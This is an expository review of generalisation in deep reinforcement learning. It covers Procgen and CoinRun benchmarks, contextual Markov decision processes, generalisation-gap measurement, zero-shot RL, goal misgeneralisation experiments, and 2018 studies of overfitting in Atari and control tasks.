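# Generalisation in deep reinforcement learning, and the roles of task complexity and robustness

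## Reinforcement learning and the problem of new environments

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error, using a numerical score that separates good outcomes from bad. In deep reinforcement learning, the program stores what it learns in a neural network. This method has produced strong video game players and capable controllers for simulated robots, but many of these systems fail when the game level or the robot's surroundings change even slightly. Researchers who work on generalisation study why these systems fail and what kind of training would let them cope with situations they did not encounter during training.

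### An agent in a maze

Researchers call the learning program an agent and the world it acts in an environment. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) presented Procgen, a set of sixteen games used as test environments. In one of them, the agent is a mouse in a maze. At each time step the mouse receives an observation, which is a colour image of the maze measuring 64 by 64 pixels, and chooses an action (up, down, left or right). It earns a reward of 10 for reaching a piece of cheese in the maze and no reward for anything else. An episode is one attempt, from the starting square until the mouse reaches the cheese or runs out of time, and the return is the total reward over an episode.

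Most algorithms also discount later rewards, multiplying a reward that arrives after t steps by γ^t, where γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.999, which Cobbe and colleagues used for their main algorithm, cheese worth 10 counts for about 9.8 if it is 20 steps away and about 8.2 if it is 200 steps away, so a shorter route is worth more.

The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses actions from what it observes. The policy may be probabilistic, so that at a certain fork the agent goes left nine times in ten. Many agents also learn a value function, which predicts the return from a given state if the agent keeps following its policy. Lyle (2022), in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, notes that learning these predictions often helps an agent learn to behave well. If a mouse in the maze enters a new corridor and finds the cheese sooner than its value function predicted,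 it has evidence that the turn was a good one. The algorithm then makes that turn more likely next time, and over millions of steps these small corrections form a policy.

For one small maze, a table with the best move for every square would serve as a policy. A table of images would not, because there are far too many possible images and the table gives no move for an image without an entry. A deep network is used instead. Each of its layers forms weighted combinations of the previous layer's outputs and passes them through a non-linear function, and training adjusts the weights. Because the same weights process every image, the network gives an answer even for a maze it was not trained on, but the answer is not guaranteed to be good. A large network can also store its training mazes more or less one by one. Lyle uses arithmetic to illustrate the difference between memorising and generalising.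 Someone who has memorised the multiplication tables recalls those products quickly, while someone who has learned how to multiply can handle pairs of numbers that were never in the tables.

### Testing where the agent trained

Suppose the mouse trains on a single maze, in which the route to the cheese is right, right, up. A policy that always plays those three moves and ignores the image earns 10, and so does a policy that works out the route from the walls in the image. We therefore cannot distinguish the two policies by their scores on that maze.

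Deep reinforcement learning long relied on benchmarks of which the best known are Atari, a collection of old console games, and MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which agents move jointed bodies. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that both evaluate a policy on exactly the environment in which it trained. In supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples such as photographs with captions, researchers normally set some examples aside and test the model on those instead. OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning* likens the Atari practice to testing a supervised model on its own training set. According to Kirk and colleagues, policies developed this way do badly on slightly adjusted levels, and often fail when only the random seed that initialises the environment changes.

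Atari games differ greatly from one another, but within each game, according to Cobbe and colleagues, agents keep meeting near-identical states. Earlier researchers tried to add variation by making the console sometimes repeat the agent's last action, or by playing natural video behind the game. Cobbe and colleagues consider both fixes superficial. To approximate the Atari setup, they had agents play the Procgen games in a fixed sequence of levels, moving on after each success and starting over after a failure. Training scores rose steadily, and in most games the agents became competent at the first several levels, though they rarely got past the twentieth. But when the experimenters shuffled the order of the levels at test time, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the games in general.

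Training on more levels helps agents generalise, but mazes remain difficult. OpenAI trained agents on 20,000 random mazes and still found a sizeable generalisation gap, which is the difference between average return on training levels and on test levels.

### From one maze to a family of mazes

The standard mathematical model of a reinforcement learning task is the Markov decision process, which Kirk and colleagues write as M = (S, A, R, T, p). For one fixed maze the parts are these:

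- S is the set of states, one for each square where the mouse can stand.
- A is the set of actions, the four moves.
- R(s, a, s′) is the reward for going from state s to state s′ by action a: 10 if s′ is the square with the cheese, otherwise 0.
- T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Procgen's mazes contain no chance, so this is always 1 or 0.
- p(s₀) is the distribution over starting states.

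"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected return, E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], where r₀, r₁, … are the successive rewards. If the agent sees only part of the state, the process is partially observable and a policy needs memory to do well. An example is a harder version of the game that shows only a small patch around the mouse.

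This describes only one maze, so it does not cover how an agent performs in new ones. The contextual Markov decision process adds a context c, a set C of possible contexts and a distribution p(c) over that set. The context determines which level the agent faces. In the maze game, it is the seed, a number from which the program builds the walls and places the cheese. A full state is now a pair, the mouse's square and the seed. The context cannot change within an episode, so the mouse stays in the same maze throughout. Everything except the set of actions may vary with the context, including the starting square, the reward, the effect of each move and the look of the image.

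Hallak and colleagues, who introduced the model in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (2015), explain why they kept the context separate instead of making it part of the state in one large process. For example, a single process covering two mazes of nine squares each has 18 states, so its transition table for one action has 18 × 18 = 324 entries. Half of them describe jumps from one maze to the other and are always zero. Two separate nine-by-nine tables hold the same information in 162 entries. The combined process also obscures that the two mazes are versions of one game, a fact that any generalising agent has to exploit.

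Seeds are only one kind of context. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (2025) also lists obstacle positions, layout geometry and the physical parameters that govern motion. Kirk and colleagues suggest that in medicine the context could be the patient, since patients differ in how they respond to the same treatment. An agent may or may not observe its context directly. The mouse sees the walls that the seed produced but never receives the seed itself, and a robot on an icy floor may have to infer the friction from how its feet slip.

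Contexts make it easy to define the split between training and test data that is standard in supervised learning. The experimenter chooses a training set C_train and a test set C_test, both from C. The agent trains only on levels from C_train, and its score is its average return over levels from C_test. Researchers call the problem zero-shot because the agent gets no further training on the test levels. In the version Kirk and colleagues describe, the mouse trains for 25 million steps on 200 equally likely seeds, then faces mazes from the full range of seeds.

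Definitions differ on whether the training and test sets may overlap. *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) requires them to have no context in common. Procgen's full range includes the 200 training seeds, but they are such a small part of it that the overlap makes no practical difference.

### Procedural generation and the two kinds of new level

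Such experiments need more levels than is practical to draw by hand, so an algorithm creates them, a method called procedural generation. Procgen builds its mazes with Kruskal's algorithm, which starts from a grid of closed cells and goes through the walls in random order, removing a wall if the cells on its two sides are not yet connected. In the finished maze, exactly one route joins any two cells. Procgen also picks the maze's size at random, from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25. The seed determines the maze, and two different seeds rarely give the same one.

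When test seeds come from the same distribution as the training seeds, the test is in-distribution. The mouse has never met these particular mazes, but they are the kind it trained on. An out-of-distribution test draws its levels from a different distribution. For example, the mouse might train on mazes up to 15 by 15 and then face only larger ones. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) sets a stricter condition, which is that the training and test distributions must have different supports (the sets of contexts they cover). A test that drew from the same set of possible mazes as training, but drew large ones more often, would not qualify.

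An experimenter who can set only the seed can choose how many levels the agent trains on, but little else. The seed determines a maze's size, walls and cheese position all at once, so the experimenter cannot use it to request a larger maze. Kirk and colleagues therefore distinguish environments that accept only a seed from controllable ones, which let the experimenter set size, friction or colour directly. Of the 55 environments in their survey, 21 use seed-based generation, some of them together with controllable settings.

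No agent can generalise to every conceivable change. Training could not prepare the mouse for a test maze that looks like all the others but where "left" moves it right and the cheese gives a penalty. Kirk and colleagues point out that generalisation always requires some assumption about what training and test levels share, even if it is unstated. A claim about what agents need in order to generalise is therefore about a particular family of levels, and may not hold for others.

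### Two claims, and two meanings of "prerequisite"

One proposal is that an agent must train on complex tasks before it can generalise, and another is that it must behave robustly. These ideas come from partly separate lines of work, and the thesis that agents need both is a reconstruction that combines them.

Task complexity is how much a task demands of a policy, through its states, goals, actions, length and any other agents present. Task diversity is how much the training levels differ from one another. For example, a three-by-three grid allows 192 different mazes with a single route between any two cells. A mouse trained on all 192 would have diverse but simple training, while a mouse trained on one 25-by-25 maze would have a more complex task but no diversity. Cobbe and colleagues' conclusion that diverse levels are essential therefore does not automatically extend to complex levels.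 Rajan, Borja and colleagues (2019) report the argument that researchers made the dynamics of their tasks ever more complex while paying little attention to the range of states and rewards, and that this produced brittle agents.

Robustness means keeping performance up under disturbances and on the worst levels, not only on average. A robust mouse still finds the cheese when an occasional move goes wrong, and there is no type of maze in which it always gets lost. It is not obvious that robustness can be a precondition of generalising. Kirk and colleagues treat robust reinforcement learning, which optimises for the worst case within a range of possible environments, as a sub-problem of generalisation. If they are right, a robust agent has already generalised in one respect, so it makes little sense to ask which comes first.

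The word "prerequisite" is ambiguous. It can express a causal claim, that complex training or robust behaviour brings about generalisation and an agent will not generalise without it. This is stronger than saying that complexity or robustness helps, since a single agent that generalised well after simple training would refute it. The word can also express a claim about measurement, that a good score is evidence of generalisation only if the tasks are complex enough and the standard of success is strict enough. Cobbe and colleagues do not separate the two claims when they write that diverse environments are essential to "adequately train and evaluate" agents. *The NetHack Learning Environment*, by Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues, is closer to the measurement claim. It ties progress in the field to environments that test the limits of current methods, and offers the dungeon game NetHack as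 one.

The maze game shows why measurement deserves separate treatment. To find the score an agent could get trivially, Cobbe and colleagues trained policies with the observations masked out, so the mouse was in effect blind. It still averaged 4 out of 10 on the hard setting and 5 out of 10 on the easy one. Because the cheese is the only source of reward, the blind mouse must have found it in about four in ten hard mazes and half of the easy ones. A score of 5 on unseen easy mazes would therefore be no evidence that an agent had learned to read a maze, however it had been trained.

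Robustness also matters when measuring generalisation. In *Proposal*, Meulemans, Lindner and Dorner plan experiments on how generalisation scales with problem complexity. They would count an agent as generalising sufficiently only if it passes a threshold on almost all test tasks. They prefer this to an average score because very high scores on some tasks can hide complete failure on others. They also want enough test tasks at the intended level of complexity, even when training includes easier ones.

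Testing the two readings requires different experiments. To test the causal reading, a researcher would train several groups of agents on tasks of different complexity and then test them all on the same unseen levels. To test the measurement reading, the researcher would give the same agents tests of different complexity. If a blind mouse and a sighted one score similarly on small mazes but very differently on large ones, the small mazes were a poor test.

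## What counts as generalising, and how it is measured

To test whether complex training or robust behaviour helps agents generalise, researchers score the agents on unseen levels. The answer depends on which levels the experimenter picks, what the score counts, and what the agent is allowed to learn before the test. A score alone can mean little, since even a blind mouse can find the cheese in half of the easy mazes.

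### The test score and the generalisation gap

Kirk and colleagues call the standard problem zero-shot policy transfer. Their definition uses a contextual Markov decision process M, with its context set C and distribution p(c). Restricting M to a subset C′ gives a smaller process, written M|C′, in which contexts outside C′ never occur and the others keep their relative frequencies. The expected return of a policy π is its average over levels:

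R(π, M) = E[R(π, M_c)], with c drawn from p(c),

where M_c is the single level that context c produces. The learning algorithm gets a fixed budget of steps in M|C_train, and its task is to produce the policy with the highest R(π, M|C_test). In the same notation, the generalisation gap is

GenGap(π) = R(π, M|C_train) − R(π, M|C_test).

Ranking agents by generalisation gap alone can favour the worse one. If a mouse averages 9 on its training mazes and 6 on unseen ones, its gap is 3. A second mouse moves at random and, because the mazes are large, finds the cheese only one time in ten. It averages 1 on both sets of mazes, so its gap is 0.

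The gap can also shrink without any improvement in generalisation. If a change to the algorithm lowers the first mouse's training score from 9 to 7 and leaves its test score at 6, the gap falls from 3 to 1, but the mouse is no better in new mazes. If the test mazes are easier than the training mazes, the gap may be zero or negative even though the mouse has learned little that carries over.

Researchers still report the gap between training and test scores, and Kirk and colleagues give a reason. Benchmark games are usually very unlike the tasks people eventually want to use an algorithm for, and an algorithm's scores can vary widely between tasks. Someone who applies an algorithm to a new task will see its training score there first, and a small gap on earlier benchmarks gives some assurance that its performance after deployment will stay close to that score. Kirk and colleagues nevertheless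 recommend judging algorithms first by test performance, and using the gap to break ties or when a predictable score matters more than a high one.

Test averages can hide consistent failure on some levels, an objection that Meulemans and colleagues raise. A mouse that averages 6 may solve every maze six times in ten, or it may always solve six mazes in ten and never solve the other four. Measures of performance on the worst levels, such as conditional value at risk, distinguish these cases.

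### Interpolation, recombination and extrapolation

Two agents with the same test score may have faced very different tests. Kirk and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated world whose context consists of two numbers, friction and gravity. During training, one of them varies between 0.5 and 1 while the other stays at 1. Test levels can relate to these training levels in several ways.

| Friction | Gravity | Relation to training | Kind of generalisation |
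|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | Both values seen, and seen together | Interpolation |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Both values seen, never together | Combinatorial interpolation |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | Friction below anything seen | Extrapolation |
| 1.1 | 1.5 | Both values above anything seen | Extrapolation |

Combinatorial interpolation is the recombination of known parts. Kirk and colleagues also define it as the region inside the convex hull of the training contexts (the smallest shape without dents that contains them all). The two definitions do not quite agree. In this example the hull is a triangle, and the point (0.5, 0.5) lies outside it, although the survey gives that point as a case of recombination. The survey's examples fit the reading in the table, values seen separately but never together, rather than the geometric definition.

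The survey borrows further terms from research on language. An agent that has learned to stack blocks shows systematicity if it can build new arrangements of familiar blocks, and productivity if it can build taller or more complicated stacks than those in training. Testing for systematicity requires new combinations of known values, and testing for productivity, values beyond the training range.

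Interpolating along a factor with a natural order, such as the number of enemies, is probably the easiest of these tests. New combinations that involve an unordered factor, such as a colour scheme, are harder. Extrapolating along an ordered factor is harder again, and an entirely new value of an unordered factor is hardest of all. Kirk and colleagues see no reason to expect a standard reinforcement learning policy to respond correctly to values that were absent from training. They think such cases call for prior knowledge, a network with suitable built-in assumptions, or some way of adapting during the test.

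This scheme does not single out distance to the goal. In *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025) ask whether a policy that has learned to reach nearby goals can reach distant ones when the dynamics and observations stay the same. They argue that it can, under certain assumptions. Suppose the mouse makes the best move towards any goal within five steps, wherever it stands. Suppose also that its first move towards a far goal is always the same as its first move towards a waypoint on the best route there, a property they call planning invariance. A goal ten steps away has a waypoint five steps away. The mouse already moves correctly towards the waypoint, so it moves correctly towards the goal. Repeating the argument doubles the distance each time, from ten steps to twenty and so on.

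Myers and colleagues prove this for policies that choose actions using a learned distance that obeys the triangle inequality, so a detour through a third point never counts as shorter than the direct route. The proof requires the short trips to cover every part of the maze, so it applies to new pairs of start and goal within the area already visited and gives no guarantee for squares the mouse has never visited.

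### Adaptation and "zero-shot RL"

Zero-shot policy transfer allows no further training and gives the agent no data from the test levels in advance. An agent whose policy has a memory may still adjust within an episode. For example, a robot that feels its feet slip and walks more carefully for the rest of the episode still counts as zero-shot, because its network weights stay fixed and it carries no memory into the next episode. If engineers let the robot practise on ice and update its weights before scoring it, they are measuring adaptation instead.

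Kirk and colleagues give practical reasons for the stricter test. Many agents learn too slowly or too dangerously to be trained where they will be used, so they must perform reasonably well as soon as they are deployed. Checking a policy for safety also takes a lot of work, and an auditor would probably have to repeat it after every update. Kirk and colleagues accept that some adaptation will often be possible in practice, and that performing well at once may trade off against learning well later. Ranking agents by zero-shot score may therefore give a different order from ranking them by how fast they improve.

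Zero-shot reinforcement learning, or "zero-shot RL", is a separate line of research with almost the same name. *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a setting in which the agent first learns from recorded moves in a single Markov decision process, without any rewards. Someone then specifies a task as a reward function, and the agent must produce a good policy for it from a small sample of states labelled with their rewards, without further fine-tuning. The reward changes between tasks while the dynamics stay the same. In the maze game, the mouse would study one maze with no cheese in it and then have to head for whichever square the experimenter named.

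The methods separate the places a policy visits from the rewards in those places. For a given first move and policy, let m(x) be the discounted number of future visits to square x, and let r(x) be the reward there. The value of the move is the sum of m(x) × r(x) over all squares, so it can be recalculated for different rewards without new experience. If m is 0.8 for the square by the door and 0.3 for the square by the window, a reward of 10 by the door gives the move a value of 8, and the same reward by the window gives it a value of 3.

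A new reward usually requires a new policy, and every policy has its own m. The agent therefore learns a family of policies in advance, each identified by a vector z, and uses the labelled states to choose the z that suits the new reward. In *TD-JEPA*, Bagatella, Pirotta and colleagues (2025) find z by linear regression of the rewards on learned features of the states. They report that, on 65 tasks across 13 datasets of locomotion, navigation and object manipulation, their method matched or outperformed the best earlier zero-shot methods, especially when the agent observed only images.

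Results of this kind are evidence that an agent can take on new goals in a familiar environment, but not evidence of how it would perform in a new maze. Using the labelled states would also break the rules of zero-shot policy transfer, which allows no data from the test, so scores from the two fields are not comparable.

### CoinRun and Procgen

Much of the evidence on how agents handle new levels with an unchanged goal comes from CoinRun and from the Procgen suite that grew out of it. In CoinRun, which OpenAI introduced in 2018, a character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right without touching any of the moving or stationary obstacles in between, which are fatal. The coin is the only source of reward, and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps. OpenAI made the game easy enough that agents with enough training levels and training time learn a near-optimal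 policy for all levels. So if such an agent does badly after training on few levels, the game's difficulty is unlikely to be the reason.

Cobbe and colleagues made CoinRun the first of the Procgen games and set out an easy and a hard protocol. In the easy setting, the agent trains on 200 levels for 25 million steps, as the mouse did. In the hard setting, it trains on 500 levels for 200 million steps. Both test on the full range of levels. The easy setting exists mainly to reduce computation, since training on one game takes about 3 hours on a graphics processor, compared with 24 in the hard setting. *Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the 200-level version as common practice and reports performance over the last 100,000 steps, averaged over 100 evaluation episodes.

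Cobbe and colleagues measured how scores on unseen levels depend on the number of training levels. For each game, they built training sets of between 100 and 100,000 levels and trained an agent on each set for 200 million steps with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm. With small sets, the agents overfitted strongly in almost every game. They needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores. The 500 levels of the hard protocol are near the point where generalisation starts to appear, which helps the benchmark separate good algorithms from poor ones.

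In many games, training scores also rose once the training set had passed a certain size. In supervised learning, training performance usually falls as the training set grows, because a larger set is harder to fit. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to an implicit curriculum. A large set contains levels of many difficulties, and an agent that generalises among them can use what it learns on one level to make progress on another. They also trained PPO in eight of the games on a single hard level, where random play almost never earns a reward. After 200 million steps, it averaged 0 in all eight. Variety among levels therefore helped agents in these games to learn at all, whether or not they later faced new levels.

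Raw scores from different games are not comparable, so Cobbe and colleagues rescale them:

normalised return = (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min).

R_min is the score of a policy trained without visual input, and R_max is a score at or near the best possible. A mouse that averages 7 gets a normalised score of (7 − 5) / (10 − 5) = 0.4 on easy mazes, where R_min is 5, and (7 − 4) / (10 − 4) = 0.5 on hard mazes, where R_min is 4. A normalised score of 1 does not always mean perfect play, because for two games with no obvious practical maximum, Cobbe and colleagues set R_max at the score PPO reached after 8 billion steps.

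In 2020 Procgen was the basis of a competition at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes the competition as the first, to the organisers' knowledge, to isolate generalisation across a broad set of procedurally generated tasks. Kirk and colleagues report that several methods have since improved on the training and test scores of standard algorithms. The 2019 results are therefore a baseline and a poor measure of what the best agents can do now. Later results can be compared fairly only if they use the same difficulty setting, number of levels and number of steps. Kirk and colleagues warn that even subtle differences in protocol can favour one method over another.

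### Finding out which variation defeats an agent

A mouse that averages 6 on unseen mazes fails in some of them, and Procgen makes it hard to find out why. The mazes may have been too large, the cheese in unusual places, or the background unfamiliar. Because the seed determines all of these together, Kirk and colleagues argue that a purely procedural benchmark can test only overall generalisation. To isolate a specific weakness, a researcher would have to label the generated levels or take the generator apart. It is also hard to verify that a test level combines familiar elements in a new way.

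In their survey, Kirk and colleagues are equally cautious about a common protocol in which the agent trains on almost the entire range of seeds and is tested on the few held back. This checks whether the agent has memorised its levels, but little more. They still think it should replace the old habit of testing agents on their training environment.

They recommend keeping procedural generation for the details while the experimenter controls the factors of interest. Obstacle Tower, a game in which the agent climbs through a three-dimensional building, generates its floor plans procedurally but allows direct control over how they look. MiniHack, which builds on NetHack, has a description language in which a researcher can specify as much of a level as an experiment needs and randomise the rest.

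Of the 55 environments in the survey, 42 vary the states an agent encounters, which is relatively easy to program. Only 19 vary the dynamics, and only 20 vary the reward. Just one environment varies the dynamics alone, and none varies the reward alone.

A more recent benchmark separates these factors. Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues (2026), in *Building2Building*, simulate the heating, ventilation and air conditioning of 6,000 buildings, with 1,000 variants each of six types, from houses to medium-sized offices. The agent controls equipment such as fans and dampers, and its reward balances comfort against energy use. The benchmark has four kinds of test:

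- For new goals, the building stays the same and the reward changes, for example through different target temperatures.
- For new dynamics, the reward and the controls stay the same, while the climate and the construction of the building change.
- For new actions, the building and the reward stay the same, but the agent gains or loses controls. In one case it trains with five and must then operate ten.
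- For a new domain, the agent moves to an environment with different observations and different actions.

If an agent copes with a new target temperature but fails in a new climate, the researcher knows to look at how it handles dynamics. The dynamics test changes climate, size and insulation together, so on its own it can't show which of them caused a failure. But a researcher could sort the failures by the fixed attributes recorded for each simulated building, such as its window-to-wall ratio.

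Taboga and colleagues still list Procgen among the main benchmarks for generalisation, most of which consist of video games or robotics tasks. They cite a concern that years of work on the same few benchmarks may produce algorithms fitted to them. Their own suite is meant for studying transfer and adaptation as well as zero-shot performance, so a score on it is hard to interpret unless it is reported with the amount of further training the agent received.

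### Goal misgeneralisation

An agent can score poorly on a test even if it keeps its abilities outside the training distribution, because it may use them to pursue the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this goal misgeneralisation and contrast it with a capability failure, in which the agent no longer does anything sensible.

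The main experiment by Langosco and colleagues uses CoinRun, where the coin normally sits against a wall at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" earn exactly the same reward. They trained agents on 100,000 such levels for 200 million steps, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random accessible place. The agents still got past the obstacles to the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin. Although the reward was specified correctly, the training levels contained no evidence about which goal was intended, and "go right" was apparently easier to learn.

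"Go to the wall" would explain this behaviour equally well, so Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it passed through and kept moving right. Its value function, however, gave the highest values to positions just in front of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The policy and the value function had thus learned different substitutes for the goal, although they were trained together.

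Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and published success rates. Their trained agent collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. They also ran a simple program that switches at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right. It collected the coin in 55.50% of levels, because the coin often lies on the way. The trained agent did only 3.63 percentage points better, so its success rate alone could give the false impression that it still understood the task fairly well. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that even this small lead came from avoiding monsters and lava, and they show the agent jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

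The measured extent of the failure depends on the baseline. Langosco and colleagues compared how often an agent missed the coin but still reached the end with how often a policy that cannot see the coin would do so. Even agents that had only seen the coin at the end failed in this way less often than that policy would, so they may not have ignored the coin completely. Armstrong and colleagues note that their figures differ considerably from those of the original experiment, which used a different baseline. The main finding does not depend on the choice of baseline. Shah, Varma and colleagues replicated it in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), where an agent trained in the default setting also ran to the end and typically ignored a coin in the middle of the level.

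On ordinary unseen CoinRun levels, where the coin is still at the end, an agent that pursues the coin and one that runs right earn the same return, so a high test score and a small generalisation gap do not show which behaviour the agent has learned. The score falls once the coin is moved, but it does not show why, because an agent scores 0 whether it falls into a pit halfway through a level or clears every obstacle and runs past the coin. Langosco and colleagues therefore recorded two outcomes separately: dying or getting stuck, and reaching the end without the coin.

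Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal test. It compares how probable a path through the environment would be if something were pursuing a goal with how probable it would be if something were following an arbitrary rule from observations to actions. If the path looks goal-directed and the reward is low, the policy counts as misgeneralising its goal. On a small grid, the test assigned a probability of 0.9999 to goal pursuit for paths that led reliably to the wrong square, and 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they hit a memorised route. But they wrote these paths themselves rather than taking them from trained agents, and they concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. For a game like CoinRun, it is more practical to guess the likely substitute goal and measure how often the agent achieves it.

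Varying the coin's position in training largely removes the problem. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when only 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. Shah and colleagues trained an agent with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level, and it then collected coins throughout the level. This is extrapolation under the earlier classification, because most of the test positions lay outside the training range. That a small amount of the right variation was enough suggests that Kirk and colleagues' pessimism about extrapolation does not apply to every factor.

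The maze game required more variation in training. Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse with the cheese always in the top right-hand corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still ran to the corner. They then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around that corner and enlarged the region step by step. Test scores improved, but the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

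Armstrong and colleagues report another remedy, a proprietary algorithm from Aligned AI, the company where Armstrong works, which raised the success rate to 71.70%. Their agent had first explored 50 of the altered levels without rewards, received one bit of human feedback about which of two goals was right, and trained for another 100,000 steps on altered levels. This is adaptation, not zero-shot transfer, by the definitions above, so the result is not directly comparable with the standard agent's 59.13%.

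It is sometimes unclear what counts as generalising correctly. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. That is a mistake only if the designer wanted it to follow shape rather than colour, and the training levels were consistent with either goal. A test of generalisation therefore has to state the intended goal as well as the levels, because the training reward may not determine that goal.

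These experiments also complicate the idea that diverse training and robust behaviour lead to generalisation. Langosco and colleagues list sufficiently diverse training as one precondition of goal misgeneralisation. An agent trained on too few levels tends to memorise sequences of moves, which fail in a new level before the agent can show what goal it has learned. The CoinRun agents trained on 100,000 levels and learned to handle pits and enemies wherever they appeared. But the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so when it was moved, the agents reliably went to the end of the level instead of to the coin.

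## Why agents fail on new levels, and which methods help

An agent that runs past the coin in CoinRun still jumps over pits competently, but many agents can barely play once a level changes. In 2018 several research groups measured how small a change is enough to cause this failure, and later work has offered explanations and partial remedies.

### Three experiments from 2018

In *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018) trained agents on between 1 and 100 random seeds and tested each agent on 100 other seeds. In the Thrower task, a simulated agent throws a ball into a box whose position depends on the seed. Scores are negative, so closer to zero is better. After training on one seed, the agent averaged −101.09 on the test seeds. The average rose to −52.77 with five training seeds and −49.68 with 100, so nearly all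 the improvement came from the first five. When the researchers placed five boxes and rewarded only throws into one of them, agents overfitted even with 100 training seeds.

The form of the observations also affected overfitting. In Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, agents overfitted when they received images but showed no overfitting when they received four numbers (the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity).

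To test for memorisation directly, Zhang and colleagues corrupted the reward. They divided the states into three bins and, with a chosen probability, multiplied the reward in a bin by a random number between −1 and 1. The number was fixed for each seed, so an agent could memorise it, but it was useless on any other seed. Agents trained on one seed learned the corrupted reward. With 100 seeds there were too many arbitrary values to memorise, so the agents followed the true reward instead. In Cartpole they did so until the corruption covered every bin, leaving no true signal.

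Training on more seeds helped much less when observations were noisy. On Thrower, the score of the agent with 100 training seeds fell from −49.8 to −93.7 when the researchers added noise with a variance of 0.2 to its observations. The score of the agent with one seed fell only from −99.1 to −114.8, though it was already much lower. Learning to hit boxes in new places had therefore not made the better agent robust to sensor noise.

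Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, tested agents on the game variants built into original Atari cartridges. They used the deep Q-network (DQN), an algorithm that estimates the value of each possible action and normally takes the one with the highest estimate. They trained agents for 50 million frames on the default version of a game, then measured their scores on a variant without further training. For comparison, they trained other agents on the variant itself for the same number of frames.

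| Change to the game | Trained on the default game | Trained on the variant |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway: some cars speed up and slow down | 15.8 | 29.9 |
| Breakout: bricks stay hidden until the ball hits them | 43.4 | 67.6 |
| Space Invaders: the shields move from side to side | 258.9 | 753.6 |
| Space Invaders: aliens stay hidden until a shot hits them | 179.0 | 518.0 |
| Hero: play starts at level 5 | 82.1 | 1425.2 |

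In Freeway the player steers a chicken across a road, and the rule "go up and avoid the cars" works in every version. Farebrother and colleagues conclude that DQN had not learned this rule. The first column of scores can only be interpreted alongside the second. In another Freeway variant, the transferred agent's score of 0.1 does not show a failure to generalise, because agents trained on that variant scored 0.0.

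Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made even smaller changes. In the Atari game Amidar, the player moves along the lines of a grid, avoids five enemies and earns a reward the first time they cross each line segment. The researchers rebuilt the game so that they could alter one element of its state at a time. In one case they filled in a single segment before play began. The agent then earned about a tenth of its usual reward, even though it started slightly closer to completing the level.

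When Witty and colleagues filled in up to four segments or moved the player's starting point, the agent mostly stood still, and it often died without crossing any segments. Both altered games were still playable, since agents trained with filled segments reached 77% of the normal score and agents trained with random starting points reached 90%. Removing enemies was a poorer test, because even agents trained on that version reached only 14%. The researchers also compared the agent's value estimates with the rewards it went on to collect. In the altered states the estimates were always too high, so they could not be used to predict when the agent was about to fail.

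*Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) reports that policies trained on a single level of a Zelda game often scored below a random policy on the test levels, and that training on four levels helped only marginally. A lack of skill alone can't explain the below-random scores, because a random policy has no skill either.

### Uncertainty about the environment

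One advantage of a random policy is that it rarely repeats the same mistake forever. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) illustrate this with a guessing game in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*. At the start of an episode, the agent receives a picture of an item of clothing and guesses its label. A correct guess ends the episode. If the guess is wrong, the agent loses 1 point and must guess again for the same picture.

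In training, the best policy gives the correct label on its first guess, and a large enough network can learn to do this for every training picture. On a new picture, the policy will sometimes guess wrong. Because it is deterministic and has no memory, it will then repeat the same wrong guess for that picture at every later step.

Suppose there are three labels, and that for pictures of a certain kind the right answer is T-shirt 60% of the time, coat 30% and shirt 10%. With a discount factor of 0.99, three policies have the following expected returns:

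- Always guessing T-shirt costs nothing in 60% of cases and 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100 in the rest, an average of −40.
- Guessing T-shirt first and then choosing at random among all three labels averages about −1.2.
- Trying T-shirt, then coat, then shirt costs 1 if the answer is coat and 1.99 if it is shirt, an average of about −0.5.

All three policies do equally well on training pictures, where the first guess is always right, so training does not favour the third. Ghosh and colleagues confirmed this on a standard set of clothing images, where DQN matched the two more flexible policies on the training pictures but did worse than both on new ones.

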